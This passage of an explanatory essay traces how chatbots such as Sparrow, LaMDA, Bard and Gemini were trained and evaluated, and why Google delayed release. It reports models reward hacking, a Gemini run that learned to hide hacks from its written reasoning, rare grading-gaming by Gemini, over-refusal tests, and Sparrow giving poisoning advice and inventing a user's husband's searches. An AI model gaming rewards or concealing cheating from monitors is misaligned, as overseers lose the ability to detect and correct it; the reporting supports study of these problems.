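DeepMind acknowledged that even experts find it difficult to verify Sparrow's answers, but its researchers checked a small sample. They asked raters to have 200 ordinary conversations made up of factual questions and follow-ups, 100 with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted Chinchilla that never searched. These raters hadn't seen the rules and weren't trying to cause mistakes. Some of the researchers then looked up the claims in each reply, ignoring Sparrow's own evidence, and rated the reply on a five-point scale from false to true.

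Separately, the raters said how trustworthy they had found the system at the end of each conversation.

| | Prompted Chinchilla | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Replies true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Replies fully true | 44% | 63% |
| Conversations rated trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Conversations rated very trustworthy | 23% | 34% |

This test came closer to measuring truth than any other test of Sparrow, and the improvement of 19 percentage points is large compared with the margins of error of about three to five points. However, Sparrow had extra training and could search the web, while the baseline had neither, so the test can't separate the effects of training and search. Including a prompted Chinchilla with search, which the researchers had used in the preference test, would have helped to separate them.

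The scoring may also have made both systems look better than they were. The authors left out replies they were unsure about, which are likely to include some of the hardest claims. They didn't judge whether a reply answered the question, so a true but useless reply counted as a success. They could also often have guessed which system had written a reply, because only Sparrow showed evidence.

Even so, 18% of Sparrow's scored replies were false or mostly false, in conversations where nobody was trying to trick it. Glaese and colleagues wrote that anyone looking for incorrect answers could find them easily. Someone using Sparrow to look things up would probably have run into ordinary mistakes more often than broken rules.

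Trust rose along with accuracy, which is reassuring but doesn't show that users could tell which replies to trust. To show that, the researchers would have had to compare each rater's trust in a reply with whether that reply was true.

DeepMind also tested whether training had made the model less capable, a loss that alignment researchers call an alignment tax. Avoiding this loss had been a goal of the 2018 agenda. On MMLU, a set of 14,041 multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, Sparrow did about as well as prompted Chinchilla. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that had exposed GopherCite's weakness, the trained models did better than the prompted one. Both tests left out web search, because a search would have found many of the MMLU questions word for word. They therefore measured what the language model itself had learned. In the TruthfulQA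 test, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than the false ones, without writing an answer.

### Specific rules and a general rule

One of Sparrow's 23 rules was a catch-all against any statement that could be considered harmful. The researchers included it to test whether the specific rules were worth having. They collected 1,078 conversations with prompted Chinchilla, some of them using a less careful prompt that made violations more likely. Raters tried to make the model break one specific rule in half of the conversations and the catch-all in the other half, where they were shown the specific rules as examples of harm. Two other raters then judged each conversation against every rule.

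Raters were more likely to get Sparrow to break a particular rule when the researchers asked them to try. Asking made the biggest difference for rules such as the one against financial advice, which few raters thought to attack without being asked, even though it was on their list.

Specific rules also led to more consistent judgements. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was 0.53 when raters judged whether a conversation had broken any of the specific rules, and 0.37 when they judged whether the same conversations had broken the catch-all rule. An alpha of 0.53 still leaves a lot of disagreement, and raters agreed even less on subtle matters such as microaggressions. The higher alpha shows that specific rules are clearer, but not that the judgements are more accurate,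 because raters can agree and be wrong.

A third comparison tested two classifiers. One, like Sparrow's rule reward model, read the text of a specific rule along with the conversation. The other read only the conversation and estimated whether it broke any rule. The researchers trained both on 70% of the conversations that had targeted specific rules and tested them on the remaining 30%. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen violation as more likely to break a rule than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so random guessing would score 0.5.

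| Training data used | With the specific rules | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of it | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that used specific rules performed better with half the data than the other classifier did with all of it. Needing less data matters because attacking and rating a chatbot can upset people, although it seldom did in this project. In 12 of 533 surveys after probing, raters said the work had affected them more negatively than similar tasks without harmful language.

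The rules may not account for the whole difference in AUC. The classifier with the specific rules answered "yes" or "no" in words, which language models are already well prepared to do, while the other used a new output layer trained from scratch. The test set was also small, at about 160 conversations. A fairer comparison would have had both classifiers answer in words, one about each specific rule and the other about the catch-all.

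The catch-all rule was useful for finding harms that no specific rule covered. At least 19 of the 566 conversations in which raters tried to make the model break it contained such harms. The model gave advice on killing or poisoning people in five of them and on suicide in three. In another, it told a user that it could see her husband's Google searches and made some up. The researchers searched for conversations that looked harmful but broke no specific rule, and counted 19 after reading the 36 they found, so there may have been more.

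The list did not forbid advice on killing people, which shows how easily people overlook even an obvious and serious harm when they write rules in advance. Zuccarelli, an outside critic quoted in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, made a related objection that a fixed rule can be right in most cases and still miss rare and sensitive ones. In the same article, Geoffrey Irving said the long-term goal was many more rules, probably in a hierarchy with a few general rules at the top and a lot of detail below. The experiment supports that design because general rules helped uncover new problems and specific rules gave better training data.

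### Bias that no single answer shows

Some harms appear only across many answers. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests to name a notable scientist and names a woman 20 times. None of the 1,000 replies breaks the rule against stereotypes, because naming Isaac Newton is not a claim about women. A rater who sees one reply has no reason to object, so a reward model trained on such ratings does not lead the policy to name women more often. Glaese and colleagues called these distributional harms, and neither Sparrow's rules nor the evidence it retrieved could prevent them.

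To look for them, the researchers used questions written to expose reliance on stereotypes. If $R$ answers reinforce a stereotype and $C$ answers go against it, the bias score is

$$s=\frac{2R}{R+C}-1$$

A score of 1 means every such answer reinforces a stereotype, 0 means an even balance, and −1 means they all go against it. If 55 answers reinforce a stereotype and 45 go against it, the score is 0.10.

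The BBQ question set includes ambiguous cases. For example, a model might read a short text about an old person and a young person and have to say which was forgetful, though the text gives no clue. The right answer is "I don't know". For these questions the researchers multiplied $s$ by the share of wrong answers, so a model that rarely guesses gets a low score even if its guesses are biased.

On the ambiguous questions, the average bias score rose from 0.05 for prompted Chinchilla to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. It rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance. On Winogender, which tests how a model matches "he" or "she" to a person in a sentence, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. Winobias, a similar test, showed a much larger bias, but reinforcement learning hadn't caused it. On the test's harder questions, both models were about 36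 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer fitted a stereotype.

Most of the increase in bias scores on the ambiguous questions came from the model guessing more often. The share of correct "I don't know" answers fell from 87% to 65%, so wrong answers rose from 13% to 35%. Dividing the bias scores by the share of wrong answers gives a rough score for the guesses alone, about 0.38 before training and 0.29 after. On these averages, the guesses were no more biased than before.

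Raters may have unintentionally encouraged this, because answering usually looks more helpful than admitting ignorance. GopherCite's training similarly led it to attempt almost every question on TruthfulQA.

The size of the effect in normal use is uncertain. With its usual prompt, the model declined to answer any of the BBQ questions, so the researchers first showed it five worked examples. They argued that a model that relies on stereotypes after seeing correct answers probably relies on them elsewhere too.

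DeepMind also tested whether the models answered trivia questions about some groups of people more accurately than about others. Searching the web improved accuracy for every group on TriviaQA, the largest of three sets of questions. It also removed a link between accuracy and country on that set, but introduced links between accuracy and both gender and occupation on another.

### Replacing the raters with a model

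DeepMind paid people to decide whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Bai and colleagues used a language model for this instead. They trained in two stages, starting with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless.

In the first stage, the assistant answered a harmful request, and software then prompted it to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. In the paper's example, the assistant is asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It first recommends an app, then rewrites its answer to call hacking an invasion of privacy and advise against it. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers.

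In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A separate language model chose the less harmful answer according to one of 16 principles, picked at random each time. These choices replaced human comparisons about harm in training the reward model, and ordinary reinforcement learning followed. The language model supplied 182,831 comparisons about harm, and people supplied 135,296 about helpfulness. For comparison, DeepMind's raters had held 14,576 probing conversations with Sparrow and its earlier versions.

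People who compared the finished models found the new one less harmful than equally helpful models trained entirely on human feedback. It also explained its objections, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often replied only that it couldn't answer. But the researchers' instructions favoured the new model, because they told people to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The earlier assistant had learned from raters who had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions, which human raters could have followed too.

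Using a model as the rater also has weaknesses. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, its confidence in each choice was close to 100%. The researchers had to limit that confidence to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained assistant gave extreme answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 99% confidence corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between two answers' scores, while 60% corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. With too much training, the assistant also became overly harsh or told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile questions. This is a common form of reward hacking, in which a phrase that earns points in some conversations spreads to nearly all of them.

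Bai and colleagues saw "some commonality" between their principles and the way Sparrow's rules divided up harm. They said they had chosen their own principles ad hoc, without the careful design that went into Sparrow's rules. Anthropic (2023) later said that Claude, its commercial assistant, used a different set of principles.

The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* lists Sparrow's rules among the sources of Claude's first published constitution, along with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Techyes' *Ai startup anthropic constitutional ai safety* reproduces some of the constitution's principles. One is to choose the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user", and another repeats Sparrow's rule on medical advice almost word for word, including its exception for general questions about biology.

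Anthropic reached a different view on how specific rules should be. The Decoder reports that Anthropic got better results when it started with general principles and refined them after seeing what the model did. When Claude became too judgemental, for instance, Anthropic added a principle against that. DeepMind's experiment is firmer evidence because it compared the two kinds of rule directly, but it tested human raters and classifiers trained on fewer than 400 conversations. A more capable language model may need less help to interpret a broad principle. In January 2026 Anthropic moved further from short rules. *Claude's new constitution* presents a document that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training.

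### From rules to rubrics

OpenAI's method kept the rules specific and also had a language model check replies against them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) gives an example of grading refusals from 1 to 7. A refusal with a short apology and a statement that the model can't help gets a 7. Each fault, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by a point, and a refusal that contains forbidden content gets a 1. A language model decides whether simple statements about the reply are true, such as that it contains an apology. The researchers then fit a formula that turns these judgements into a safety score, and add that score to the output of a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

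The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. Sparrow's reward counted a threat no more heavily than a needless repetition. OpenAI's method addresses this by fitting the formula to graded examples, so that forbidden content can outweigh any number of small faults.

More recent work writes a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ is a weighted average:

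$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a question about a medicine has three criteria: the correct dose (weight 3), the main side effect (weight 1) and plain language (weight 1). An answer that omits only the side effect scores 0.8, and one that gets only the dose wrong scores 0.4. If the only criterion is matching a known correct answer, the formula becomes the ordinary reward for a checkable mathematics problem.

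A rubric can include facts, which Sparrow's rules couldn't. Sparrow's raters had to judge whether a stated dose was plausible, whereas a grader with a rubric can check it against the right dose. If the rubric is correct, the reward could reflect much more accurately whether a statement is true.

Rubrics can help even when the final answer is easy to check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer, a problem DeepMind studied with process feedback in 2022. It also cites a study in which training on both checkable problems and open-ended questions with rubrics worked better than training on either alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds that explicit criteria make the training signal easier for people to understand, one of DeepMind's stated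 reasons for splitting harm into separate rules.

Someone still has to know what belongs in each rubric. Some researchers extract criteria from web pages, which could bring back the problem of unreliable sources. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) turn to subject experts instead. Experts are more likely to notice a missing criterion, but their time is expensive, and saving human time was one of the original reasons for training a reward model. Rubrics also apply to one answer at a time, so they would miss the same distributional biases that Sparrow's rules missed.

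## How Google trained its public chatbots, according to its own documents

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, six months after DeepMind presented Sparrow. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that had learned from people's judgements without reinforcement learning. According to Google's documents, its public chatbot was running on a model trained with RLHF by December 2023 at the latest, and possibly some months earlier. The documents describe LaMDA's training in much more detail than that of the models that replaced it.

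### What people labelled for LaMDA

LaMDA succeeded Meena, Google's 2020 chatbot. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe a model with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. They pretrained it on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web pages. Making the model bigger improved its conversation but hardly made it safer. The researchers expected this, because a model trained to predict text learns from the unsafe parts as well as the safe ones.

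They therefore paid crowdworkers to judge replies. Three yes-or-no questions covered quality:

- **Sensible:** does the reply make sense and fit what came before? This isn't enough, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70%.
- **Specific:** does the reply belong to this conversation? "Me too" is a sensible answer to "I love Eurovision", but it would fit thousands of other remarks.
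- **Interesting:** is the reply likely to catch someone's attention, or is it witty, insightful or unexpected?

People checked the safety of each reply against objectives such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias, which the researchers had derived from Google's published AI principles. The third concern was groundedness, the share of replies making claims about the outside world that an authoritative source supports.

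| Purpose | Data | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6,400 conversations | Five people judged each reply, and three had to say yes |
| Safety | 8,000 conversations, 48,000 turns | Three people judged each reply, and two had to clear it on every objective |
| Groundedness | 4,000 conversations, 40,000 turns | People looked up LaMDA's claims and rewrote its replies |
| Checks on searches and rewrites | 1,000 conversations, 9,000 turns | People marked LaMDA's attempts as correct or incorrect |

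The paper gives the size of the quality data as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another, perhaps because the smaller figure counts only LaMDA's turns. On either count, all the labelled data totalled less than 0.001% of the pretraining data.

Some of the people who supplied the safety conversations chatted normally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to make LaMDA violate an objective. The last group worked much like Sparrow's adversarial raters, except that Sparrow's raters attacked one rule at a time. Thoppilan and colleagues found that most of their attackers exposed common problems but missed rare ones.

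### From labels to a reply

LaMDA uses one network both to write replies and to grade them. For grading, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict a rating of 1 or 0 from a conversation, a reply, and the name of a quality such as "sensible". To grade a new reply, software adds the name of the quality after it and checks the probability the network gives to the desired rating. This takes little extra computation because the network has already processed the conversation and the reply.

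When a user writes something, LaMDA generates several candidate replies. Software drops every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, then ranks the rest by

$$\text{score}=3\,P(\text{sensible})+P(\text{specific})+P(\text{interesting})$$

and returns the top one. Sensibleness has three times the weight of the other two because the researchers found that this worked well on all their measures.

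The researchers also had LaMDA grade 2.5 million turns of conversation from its pretraining data, kept the 800,000 that it rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned it to write replies like these.

The grading half of LaMDA is therefore a reward model, but the researchers didn't use it for reinforcement learning. The 800,000 turns came from existing conversations, so LaMDA could learn to imitate the best of them but couldn't discover better replies by trial and error. It also had fewer chances to find odd text that the grader overrated.

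### The same replies under two methods

Glaese and colleagues named two main differences between Sparrow and LaMDA in their paper. LaMDA's developers used supervised learning and ranking, while DeepMind used reinforcement learning. They also collected absolute scores, while DeepMind had raters choose between replies.

A made-up example separates the two. Suppose a user asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and the model drafts three replies. The third is dangerous, because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. A LaMDA-style grader might rate them like this:

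| Reply | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scrub it off." | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 3.35 |
| "Scrub it with washing-up liquid, then dry the wall." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 4.05 |
| "Spray on a mix of bleach and vinegar." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.40 |

The bleach reply has the highest ranking score. But with a safety threshold of 0.8, the system removes it before ranking, regardless of its quality, so the user sees the second reply.

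Now suppose raters compare the same three replies and a reward model learns from their choices. Raters who don't know about chlorine gas may prefer the confident tip to use bleach and vinegar, and the replies might score 0, 1 and 1.5. Suppose also that the model originally gave them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.5$, the best policy multiplies each share by $e^{r/0.5}$ and rescales the results to total 100%. It then recommends bleach and vinegar 60% of the time. If the raters know the danger and that reply scores −1 instead, the policy gives it about 1% of the time and recommends washing-up liquid 81% of the time.

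Like reranking, the filter doesn't change the model, so one draft in five still recommends the poisonous mixture, and the grader has to catch it each time. The filter also doesn't help if the people who supplied the safety labels knew as little about bleach as the raters in the first case.

Yes-or-no labels and comparisons also carry different information. If most people would call two replies sensible, specific and interesting, LaMDA's yes-or-no labels give both full marks, so they can't teach the grader to score the better one higher. A comparison would show which one raters prefer. But a rater who has to choose among three dangerous replies still picks one as the best, whereas yes-or-no labels would mark all three as unsafe.

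Sparrow was trained on human judgements of which replies were better and whether they broke rules, but a high preference score could offset a broken rule during training. LaMDA's threshold was stricter in this respect because it removed replies that scored too low on safety, whatever their quality.

Thoppilan and colleagues merged all of LaMDA's safety objectives into one score. They called this a key limitation because developers couldn't then give a threat more weight than a mild generalisation. They wrote the objectives for American society and said that no single set could satisfy conflicting cultural norms.

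### Looking things up after writing a draft

LaMDA could also use a calculator, a translator and a search system. It drafted a reply, then checked it. In one conversation, a user asked what it thought of the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and its draft included a claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA then searched for both names, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a fact from a gallery's website, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture.

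Crowdworkers read LaMDA's statements, decided which ones needed checking, typed their own searches and rewrote the reply with a link to the source. Google then fine-tuned LaMDA to produce the same searches and rewrites.

Glaese and colleagues regarded LaMDA's search mechanism as similar to Sparrow's, although Sparrow searches before it writes and LaMDA searches after drafting a reply. Searching afterwards can target a particular doubtful claim, but the model may keep errors from its draft.

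### How well it worked

Fine-tuning improved every measure at all three model sizes the researchers tested. The full LaMDA made sense in 92.3% of its replies, and Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that a model without fine-tuning might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world, and LaMDA gave a link in 65% of the cases that called for one.

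These figures, like GopherCite's, measure agreement with a source, which the paper says doesn't guarantee accuracy. Progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

The researchers also asked crowdworkers to write replies, as a human baseline. LaMDA beat them on interestingness and came close on several other measures, but stayed well behind on safety and groundedness. The baseline was low because the crowdworkers had little training and no financial incentive to write interesting replies.

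In a smaller test, the researchers gave LaMDA a single opening line in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest, and people asked it questions. They found 65% of its replies helpful, compared with 18% for the pretrained model with the same opening line. When asked how tall it was, the pretrained model told one user, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet," while LaMDA gave the height. Even so, about 30% of LaMDA's replies as Everest contained factual claims that nobody could trace to a known source.

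Some faults would have passed both the filter and the ranking. LaMDA sometimes promised to answer a question later, tried to end a conversation early, or made up details about the user. The researchers also warned of bias that shows up only across many replies, which DeepMind measured in Sparrow eight months later. LaMDA's paper has no comparable measurement, so it doesn't show which method handles such bias better.

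### What ran Bard, and when

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and replaced the model behind it twice before the end of the year.

| Date | Model behind Bard | Training on human judgements that Google had described |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | A lightweight version of LaMDA | Yes-or-no labels, filtering, ranking and supervised fine-tuning |
| 10 May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Instruction tuning |
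| 6 December 2023 | Gemini Pro | Supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and RLHF |

The last column covers what Google published about each family of models, which may differ from how it trained the version in the product. Thoppilan and colleagues called their model "just a recipe" from which others could eventually make versions for specific applications. Google launched Bard more than a year after their paper and could have added other training in that time.

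The PaLM 2 technical report has a similar gap. It gives results for instruction-tuned versions, which Google had fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions, but it describes no RLHF. According to the report, Google's products add further processing and their underlying models may change, so this omission is only weak evidence about whether Bard was trained with RLHF.

According to Google's overview of Bard, which the company revised during 2023, Bard drafted several versions of a reply, checked them against safety parameters, and ranked the ones that passed by quality. LaMDA used nearly the same procedure. The overview also lists RLHF among the techniques for improving Bard, but it doesn't say when this training began, so it doesn't establish whether the LaMDA version of Bard had it or only the PaLM 2 version.

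The first firm date for RLHF in Bard is therefore 6 December 2023. Google introduced Gemini that day and put a fine-tuned Gemini Pro into Bard. It said that Gemini's instruction tuning consisted of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF with a reward model. ChatGPT had used RLHF since its release a year earlier. If Google began using RLHF in Bard only with Gemini, the chatbot went without it for its first eight and a half months. If the overview describes earlier practice, that period was shorter and may have ended before most people had tried Bard.

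Google trained LaMDA on tens of thousands of human judgements, so the common claim that OpenAI used human feedback and Google did not is wrong. Before 2023, though, Google had not documented training a public chatbot with reinforcement learning on such judgements.

### Gemini's mixture of methods

With Gemini, Google also adopted a version of Anthropic's Constitutional AI. It gave a language model Google's content policies and had the model revise replies and choose between candidate replies. Human preferences were one of several training signals.

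By Gemini 2.5, in 2025, the reward had two parts. A reward model was trained on human preference data, and a "critic", a language model given a prompt and a rubric, graded replies against written criteria. This is close to a combination of Sparrow's two reward models, with a language model now doing much of the work of applying the rules. Google also put more of its computing power into reinforcement learning and used rewards that software can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests.

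*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update that Google DeepMind published in 2026, casts doubt on how much reinforcement learning contributes to Gemini's good behaviour. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning. The company's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned them on Gemini's own mixture of examples. The team then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through the later stages of training.

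The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- refusing harmless requests that look harmful, and answering harmful ones;
- choosing badly in dilemmas meant to reveal misalignment;
- noticing that a prompt was a test;
- cheating when asked to speed up a program, with a timing script that the model couldn't edit;
- misbehaving on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

The two sets of models scored about the same throughout. The team had not expected this, and concluded that supervised fine-tuning was a good stage at which to change Gemini's behaviour.

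The tests only covered safety, and most of the benefit of reinforcement learning for Gemini could lie in usefulness or in solving hard problems. The comparison also left out the pretrained models without fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from that of pretraining. One reader of the post suggested another explanation, that Google's team might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety.

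Another reader asked where the examples came from, which matters more here. If earlier models trained with RLHF wrote some of them, a new model could pick up the effects of RLHF by imitation. The experiment would then show that Google no longer needs to repeat the training, but it wouldn't show that Google never needed it. The team limited its claim to Gemini and said future versions might differ.

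### What the documents leave out

The LaMDA paper gives the number of conversations people labelled, how many people judged each reply, how many had to agree and how the scores combine. For the first Gemini models and Gemini 2.5, Google did not disclose how many comparisons went into the reward models, how often raters agreed, or how much weight a human preference has against a critic's grade. Without those figures, outsiders can't use Gao and colleagues' findings on reward model size and data to judge how long Gemini could train against its reward models before its answers got worse.

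Google's newest report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also devotes little space to training. The section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9, in a document of more than 90 pages. Most of the rest covers what the finished model can do and how Google guards against misuse. This helps readers judge whether a model is dangerous, but gives them little information about which part of its training made it so.

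Google has also published documents late. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. The following month, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explained that model cards give essential information and that the company publishes a detailed technical report once per family of models. Google published the report for the 2.5 family after making the series generally available, so people could use the preview for months before they could read how Google said it had trained the model.

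### A penalty on the wrong text

Google did describe one training mistake in useful detail. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for this cheating, known as reward hacking, to the written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

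The model mostly learned to hack without mentioning it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, quotes the figures from the safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

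Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of hacks a developer could miss when reading the reasoning would have quadrupled, but someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to a model like Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa gave the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also reported that Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases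 during training.

In the Atari experiments, raters could see an exploit in the next batch of clips, but here the training removed the sign people would have used to notice the problem.

How easily a model can do this depends partly on how well it controls its own reasoning. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this control, existed. Cheng reports that the model later scored higher on CoTControl than any model current at the time, and that even weaker Gemini models tended to control their reasoning better than OpenAI's models.

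## Why Google's products at first used other methods

Google's researchers trained LaMDA with labels, filtering and ranking instead of reinforcement learning, and the company kept its chatbots from the general public until 2023. Executives have said a lot about the delayed release but very little about the training method. Their reasons for the delay don't explain the choice of method, because DeepMind used reinforcement learning on Sparrow and held it back too.

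### Sparrow stays in the laboratory

When DeepMind presented Sparrow in September 2022, Geoffrey Irving told VentureBeat that the company had not deployed it because "it has a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He wouldn't predict whether Sparrow would be more useful as a general assistant, like Alexa, or in some narrower business, and said "We're not close to there." He wanted it to handle other languages and dialects first, and to give the same answer in Spanish as in English. He also wanted people outside DeepMind to help set its rules.

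These reasons agree with DeepMind's own tests, in which reinforcement learning increased some of Sparrow's social biases. Irving also stated them two months before ChatGPT came out, when he had no need to explain why a competitor had got ahead. His statement is therefore better evidence than most later explanations.

By January 2023 the plan had changed. Demis Hassabis told Time magazine that Sparrow might go into a "private beta", a trial with invited users, that year. The Independent presented Sparrow as a rival to ChatGPT that, unlike ChatGPT, could cite sources. In the Time interview, Hassabis also said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" and urged competitors to be more careful.

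Hassabis was still undecided about the details when he spoke to a Swiss newspaper at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month. In Fulterer (2023), *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, he said that mistakes don't matter much in a chatbot meant for entertainment but matter more in medical advice, and that nobody can test a learning system completely. His colleagues were working out what their product had to be able to do before the public could use it. He thought they might start with a beta version, and hinted that it would cite sources and draw on Google's large store of organised knowledge.

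The newspaper published the interview on 6 February, the day Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA, not Sparrow. As of 2 March, a wider release of Sparrow was still expected, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March and merged DeepMind with the Brain team on 20 April. DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public, and it doesn't seem to have explained why. It could have run a small private trial without announcing it.

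Judging by the order of events, the most likely explanation is that Google needed one answer to ChatGPT and already had Bard, and that DeepMind's engineers had a new project. By the time of the merger, they were working with the Brain team on Gemini, according to ETCentric's *Google Restructures AI Research Units into Google DeepMind*, which cites a TechCrunch report.

### Fear of errors

In 2022, Google let some people try LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an app that restricted what the model could do. When Sparrow appeared, The Decoder's *Deepmind's new chatbot is "more helpful, correct, and harmless"* described Google as testing LaMDA heavily inside the company and releasing it in small steps.

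After ChatGPT became popular, employees asked at a company-wide meeting in December 2022 whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of "reputational risk". *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT because of 'risk'*, an Independent article based on CNBC's report of the meeting, adds that the company feared answers that sounded right but were badly wrong.

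The fear was reasonable, because DeepMind's researchers had judged 18% of Sparrow's scored replies to be false or mostly false. At that rate, a service answering a million questions a day would give 180,000 such answers daily, under the name of Google, which people trust for looking things up.

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, also said that public relations concerns kept Google from releasing its chatbot, in an October 2023 podcast interview with Kantrowitz, *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. Google's leaders remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot with a teenager's personality that began producing Nazi remarks almost overnight. Nemade thought OpenAI cared much less about its image and was willing to release something imperfect, then fix it with its users. Dean's explanation had hardly changed by August 2026. Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot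 before OpenAI, didn't release it because…* (2026) reports that he said the chatbot didn't always get things right by the standards of search and had some safety issues.

Fear of errors is the best-documented reason for Google's caution about releasing chatbots, but it can't explain why LaMDA's researchers chose one training method over another. That fear would apply however a chatbot was trained. LaMDA learned from yes-or-no labels and Sparrow from preference comparisons and rules, and neither got a general release in 2022.

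Fear of errors also doesn't explain why Google's caution ended when it did. Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and nobody had solved the problem of false answers in the meantime. But competition had made it risky to wait. Fortune (2023) wrote that ChatGPT had reportedly set off a "code red" at Google, and that Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January.

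Nemade was convinced that Google would have withheld the technology if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act. Pichai has since said that Google was working out how to release it, and that he could imagine Google shipping the product perhaps nine months later had events gone differently. Nobody can test either claim. AI Test Kitchen gives Pichai's version some support, since Google would not have shown LaMDA to outsiders if it had meant to keep it secret. But AI Test Kitchen was a restricted demonstration, still far from a product.

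### Fear for the search business

Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results. A chatbot that answers a question directly may leave less room for them, and each answer costs more to produce. Business writers call this the innovator's dilemma, in which an established company hesitates to sell a new product that would take customers from its profitable old one. In early 2023, The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor* called Google's official reasons credible but argued that this dilemma may have mattered more.

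The argument was the writer's own inference, but an insider later gave it some support. In an interview quoted by Windows Central, Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked at Google and went on to run Microsoft's AI business, recalled that everyone at Google had tried LaMDA. He said about half were "brutal skeptics" who thought it would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business, while the other half thought it might be the future of search. Suleyman was working for a competitor when he said this, and he listed the threat to search alongside safety and accuracy, so his account doesn't establish which concern decided the matter.

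The two fears overlap. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told Fortune (2023) that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". Microsoft made much of its money from workplace software, so it had less to lose from a wrong answer than Google did.

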